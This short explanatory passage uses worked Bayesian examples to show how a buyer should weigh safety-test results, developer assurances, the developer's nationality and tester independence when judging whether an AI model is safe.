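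A buyer who starts with 20% confidence in a Chinese model and sees it pass the test should end up at 69%. If she starts with 50% confidence in an American model and has only the developer's assurance, she should end up at 60%, so she should trust the Chinese model more. The quality of the evidence matters more than the model's nationality, but nationality still matters, since passing the same test would raise her confidence in the American model to 90%.

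A tester's country can also affect how reliable its tests are. If a law forced testers to pass politically important models, unsafe models would pass more often, and a test might be no better evidence than the developer's assurance. The buyer would then be right to stop at 39% instead of 79%. That is a large difference, so she needs evidence that testers in that country pass more unsafe models. If she has already lowered her starting probability because the developer is Chinese, lowering her trust in a sound test for the same reason would count the country twice.

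Outside checks can make up for a low starting probability that a model is safe. If the model that started at 30% also passed a second, equally reliable test with independent errors, the probability that it was safe would rise from 79% to 97%. A tester from another country helps if its staff, methods and pressures are different, but helps much less if both testers use the same faulty software.
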